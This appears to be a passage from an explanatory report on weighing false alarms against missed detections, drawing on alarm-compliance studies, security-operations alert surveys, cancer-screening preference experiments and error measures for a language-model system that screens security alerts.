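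Layman and Roden cite stronger results from laboratory experiments, in which people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time complied with it at roughly those rates. People who could not check the alarms tended to obey all of them or none. Results from driving research are more mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warning sounds whether or not they were reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which compliance hardly changed with the number of false alarms. In another simulator study it cites, false alarms helped because drivers who had stopped relying on the system coped better when it missed something.

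Surveys of security teams suggest that many alerts are never investigated, but their estimates of the share differ. BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) reports a survey of 649 practitioners in which teams investigated only 37% of their daily alerts. *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports a survey of 250 professionals in which teams left 28% uninvestigated, so they presumably investigated about 72%. In the second survey, 60% of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. Companies that sell security products commissioned or ran both surveys, and the answers are estimates from memory. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that false positives were the leading operational burden.

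Staff can cause longer-lasting misses when they change the detector to reduce false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer often adds an exclusion so that the rule no longer fires in the situation that triggers them. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted about as long when the rule was the only one in the collection for a given type of attack, so maintainers don't seem to review the riskier ones first. The study did not measure how many attacks went unnoticed because of the exclusions.

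### When false alarms cause misses

The expected-cost formula assumes that staff act on every flag. Suppose they act on only a share a of them, choosing at random, and that an ignored flag costs nothing. The detector then stops a · TPR of the OOD inputs, and the expected cost in units of one false alarm becomes

π · k · (1 − a · TPR) + (1 − π) · a · FPR.

This would be a small correction if a were constant, but a may depend on precision, which depends on the FPR, the TPR and the prevalence. If it does, an extra false alarm wastes time and also leads staff to ignore some genuine flags, so the costs of the two errors no longer simply add.

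The table shows how much this can matter by comparing detector A, which has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20%, with detector B, which has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 5%. It assumes a prevalence of 1% and that staff act on 90% of A's flags and 50% of B's.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 14% | 5% |
| Flags acted on (assumed) | 90% | 50% |
| OOD inputs stopped | 72% | 47.5% |
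| Ordinary inputs interrupted | 4.5% | 10% |

B is the better choice under the original formula once a miss costs more than 99 times as much as a false alarm. With these response rates, A is better at every cost ratio because it stops more OOD inputs and interrupts fewer ordinary ones. B would stop more OOD inputs than A only if staff acted on at least 76% of its flags.

The effect is more extreme if people match their compliance to an alarm's reliability, as they did in the laboratory. If a equals precision, the share of OOD inputs stopped is precision × recall, or 11% for A and 4% for B. Out of 10,000 inputs, A flags 80 OOD inputs and 495 ordinary ones. Lowering its threshold would then stop more OOD inputs only if it added fewer than about 13 false alarms for each additional OOD input flagged. This limit applies even if false alarms waste no time and a miss is a catastrophe. Moving from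 A's error rates to B's adds 99 false alarms for each extra catch. Under the original formula, a high enough k would justify any number of added false alarms per catch, including 99.

Limited time has a similar effect, even when staff still trust the detector. If staff can check only 500 flags per 10,000 inputs and pick them at random, they stop 70% of the OOD inputs with A, which raises 575 flags, but only 23% with B, which raises 2,075. Checking the highest scores first would work better, if the detector gives useful scores.

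All of these response rates are assumptions. Bonafide and colleagues measured delay, which is a partial miss at worst, and Layman and Roden found no clear drop in detection. None of these studies measured how the share of flags acted on changes with precision over months of real use. A developer could learn something about this by running a trial at two thresholds and recording which flags staff act on. The trial would need a realistic prevalence of OOD inputs, because at 20%, A's precision would be 80% and B's 54%, and staff would have much less reason to ignore flags from either.

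### Asking people for the ratio

Even if everyone acted on every flag, someone would still have to provide a value for k. One way to get it is a decision-threshold question, in which a researcher asks a patient or doctor how likely a disease would have to be before they wanted the follow-up test. As with net benefit, this threshold implies a cost ratio, so an answer of 10% gives a ratio of 9 and an answer of 2% gives 49. The question concerns a single case, so the person doesn't have to think about prevalence or error rates. But people find small probabilities hard to judge, and changing the answer from 1% to 2% lowers the ratio from 99 to 49.

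In choice experiments, people choose repeatedly between two tests that differ in how many cancers they find and how many false alarms they raise. Without asking for a probability, researchers can then work out how many extra false alarms people would accept for each extra cancer found. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, analysed the choices of 122 patients and healthcare professionals about CT scans of the bowel. One option was an enhanced scan that found an extra 10% of cancers, or of polyps (growths that can turn into cancer), but raised more false alarms. Medical Xpress (2014) describes a later experiment on cancers that such scans find outside the bowel, and Medical Xpress (2018) describes one on breast screening with 1,018 women.

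| Extra finding | Extra false alarms accepted for each one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 2,250 | Boone and colleagues |
| Cancer outside the bowel | 60 invasive tests | Medical Xpress |
| Bowel polyp | 6 | Boone and colleagues |
| Breast cancer | 1.72 unnecessary follow-ups | Medical Xpress |

The two extremes both concern cancer and differ by a factor of more than 1,300. It is hard to believe that people care that much more about one cancer than another. The follow-up tests differ, but the form of the question probably matters too. In the bowel experiment, people accepted a median drop of 45 percentage points in the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. At a prevalence of 0.2%, 10,000 patients include 20 with cancer, so the better scan finds 2 more and raises about 4,500 more false alarms. The same choices at a prevalence of 2% would have given a ratio of about 220. If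 people reacted to the percentages without working out the numbers of patients, the 2,250 partly reflects the prevalence that the researchers specified. (The figure of 6 for polyps seems to apply the drop to everyone scanned. Applying it only to people without polyps gives 4.5.)

Individual answers also vary widely. For bowel cancer, the middle half of the responses ran from 1,250 to more than 4,250 false alarms. A quarter of the participants were "non-traders" in the cancer scenario, whose choices reveal no rate of exchange. Patients would accept a median drop of 85 points and professionals only 25, equivalent to about 4,200 and 1,250 false alarms per cancer. Steve Halligan, a researcher on the experiment about cancers outside the bowel, attributed a similar gap there to professionals' better knowledge of what invasive tests involve. That is a reason to ask professionals, but patients are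 the ones who undergo the tests and suffer the missed cancers.

*Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* surveyed 1,018 members of the UK public about an unspecified cancer. The number of deaths prevented mattered most, ahead of the numbers of false positives and false negatives. The analysis divided participants into three groups with different preferences, the largest containing about two-thirds of them. An average trade-off ratio could therefore match few people's preferences.

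Clinicians also weigh false alarms against misses differently depending on how dangerous the condition is. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports interviews with 15 clinicians who receive computer alerts at a Boston hospital. One theme was that an alert's sensitivity should be in proportion to the seriousness of the condition, and one clinician called false positives tolerable for more serious problems. This supports setting separate costs for each severity class, though interviews with 15 people can't establish what those costs should be.

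The number of alarms an institution puts up with may not be a good guide to how it weighs misses against false alarms. The 2017 hospital study had 234 nonactionable alarms for every actionable one, which might suggest that the hospital thought one actionable alarm was worth at least 234 nonactionable ones. But in the first study, doctors picked one of four preset profiles by the child's age, and a nurse needed a doctor's order to change the limits. A ratio inferred from the alarms might therefore reflect those presets more than anyone's view of the costs.

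### Error rates for an AI system that screens alerts

Security teams now use language models to reduce the number of alerts that analysts have to read. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026), a paper on improving such systems, reports two operational measures. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of attack-related alerts that the system wrongly dismisses, and the investigation load is the share of all alerts that it sends to an analyst. According to the paper, the two must be read together, because a system that dismisses every alert has no investigation load but misses every attack.

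Investigation load is easier for a manager to use than a false-positive rate because it converts directly into staff time. For A and B at 1% prevalence, it would be 5.75% and 20.75%. But it counts both correct flags and false alarms, so it changes with the number of attacks even if the system's error rates don't.

The paper also reports the share of dismissed alerts that really are benign, as a guide to how far analysts can trust dismissals. When attacks are rare, this figure is always close to 100%. It would be 99.8% for A, 99.9% for B and 99.0% for a system that dismissed everything. Axelsson noted in 2000 that the same is true of events that raise no alarm.

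Publishing both rates still leaves out attacks that never raised an alert, because the system can only screen the alerts it receives. At the supercomputing centre, network alerts could not have detected 4 of the 11 successful attacks. If an AI system there had screened out an average of 5% of the other seven, its own FNR would have been 5%, but the overall miss rate would have been about 40%. The centre had other sources of alerts, so its real miss rate may have been much lower.

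### Misses that nobody discovers

A false alarm is recorded when someone checks the flag and finds nothing wrong, but a miss is recorded only if someone discovers it another way. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) analysed about 30 million alerts from a commercial security centre over 390 days. Based on its dealings with customers, the centre believed it had reported every incident, which suggested that the data contained no misses. But customers can only complain about attacks they know about. The study measured false alarms per day and deliberately defined no measure of missed attacks, because no single rule is meant to catch everything.

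This makes field estimates of the cost ratio lopsided. An organisation can add up the hours its staff spend on false alarms, but it knows the damage only from the misses it has found. Those may be the most harmful, since a large loss is hard to overlook, or the least harmful, if the worst intruders are also the hardest to detect. Yang and colleagues found that investigations after an attack took 53 days on average, but the centre had detected about two-thirds of those attacks on the first day, so the average is little help in estimating the cost of an attack that goes unnoticed for a year.

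Reviewers could find some misses by checking a random sample of the inputs that a detector passed, but this takes a lot of work when misses are rare, and the reviewers would have to recognise the misses they saw. At 1% prevalence, 1,000 inputs that A passed would contain about two misses, and 1,000 that B passed would contain fewer than one. In Axelsson's example, a detector that caught 70% of intrusions would miss about one intrusion for every 167,000 events it passed.

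In hospitals, video lets researchers watch the patient as well as the monitor. Bonafide and colleagues counted an alarm as actionable even if staff overlooked or misread it, so they could find failures to respond. But their method started from alarms, so it would not reveal a child whose condition worsened without setting one off.

Security researchers can count every miss if they plant the attacks themselves. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method that injects known attacks into a security centre's data and checks whether analysts identify and investigate them correctly. To test the method, the researchers compared two configurations that differed only in the number of irrelevant alerts, which is close to the experiment needed to test the theory of response-dependent costs. An FNR measured this way applies only to the attacks the researchers thought to plant, just as a benchmark's FNR applies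 only to the OOD images in its collection.
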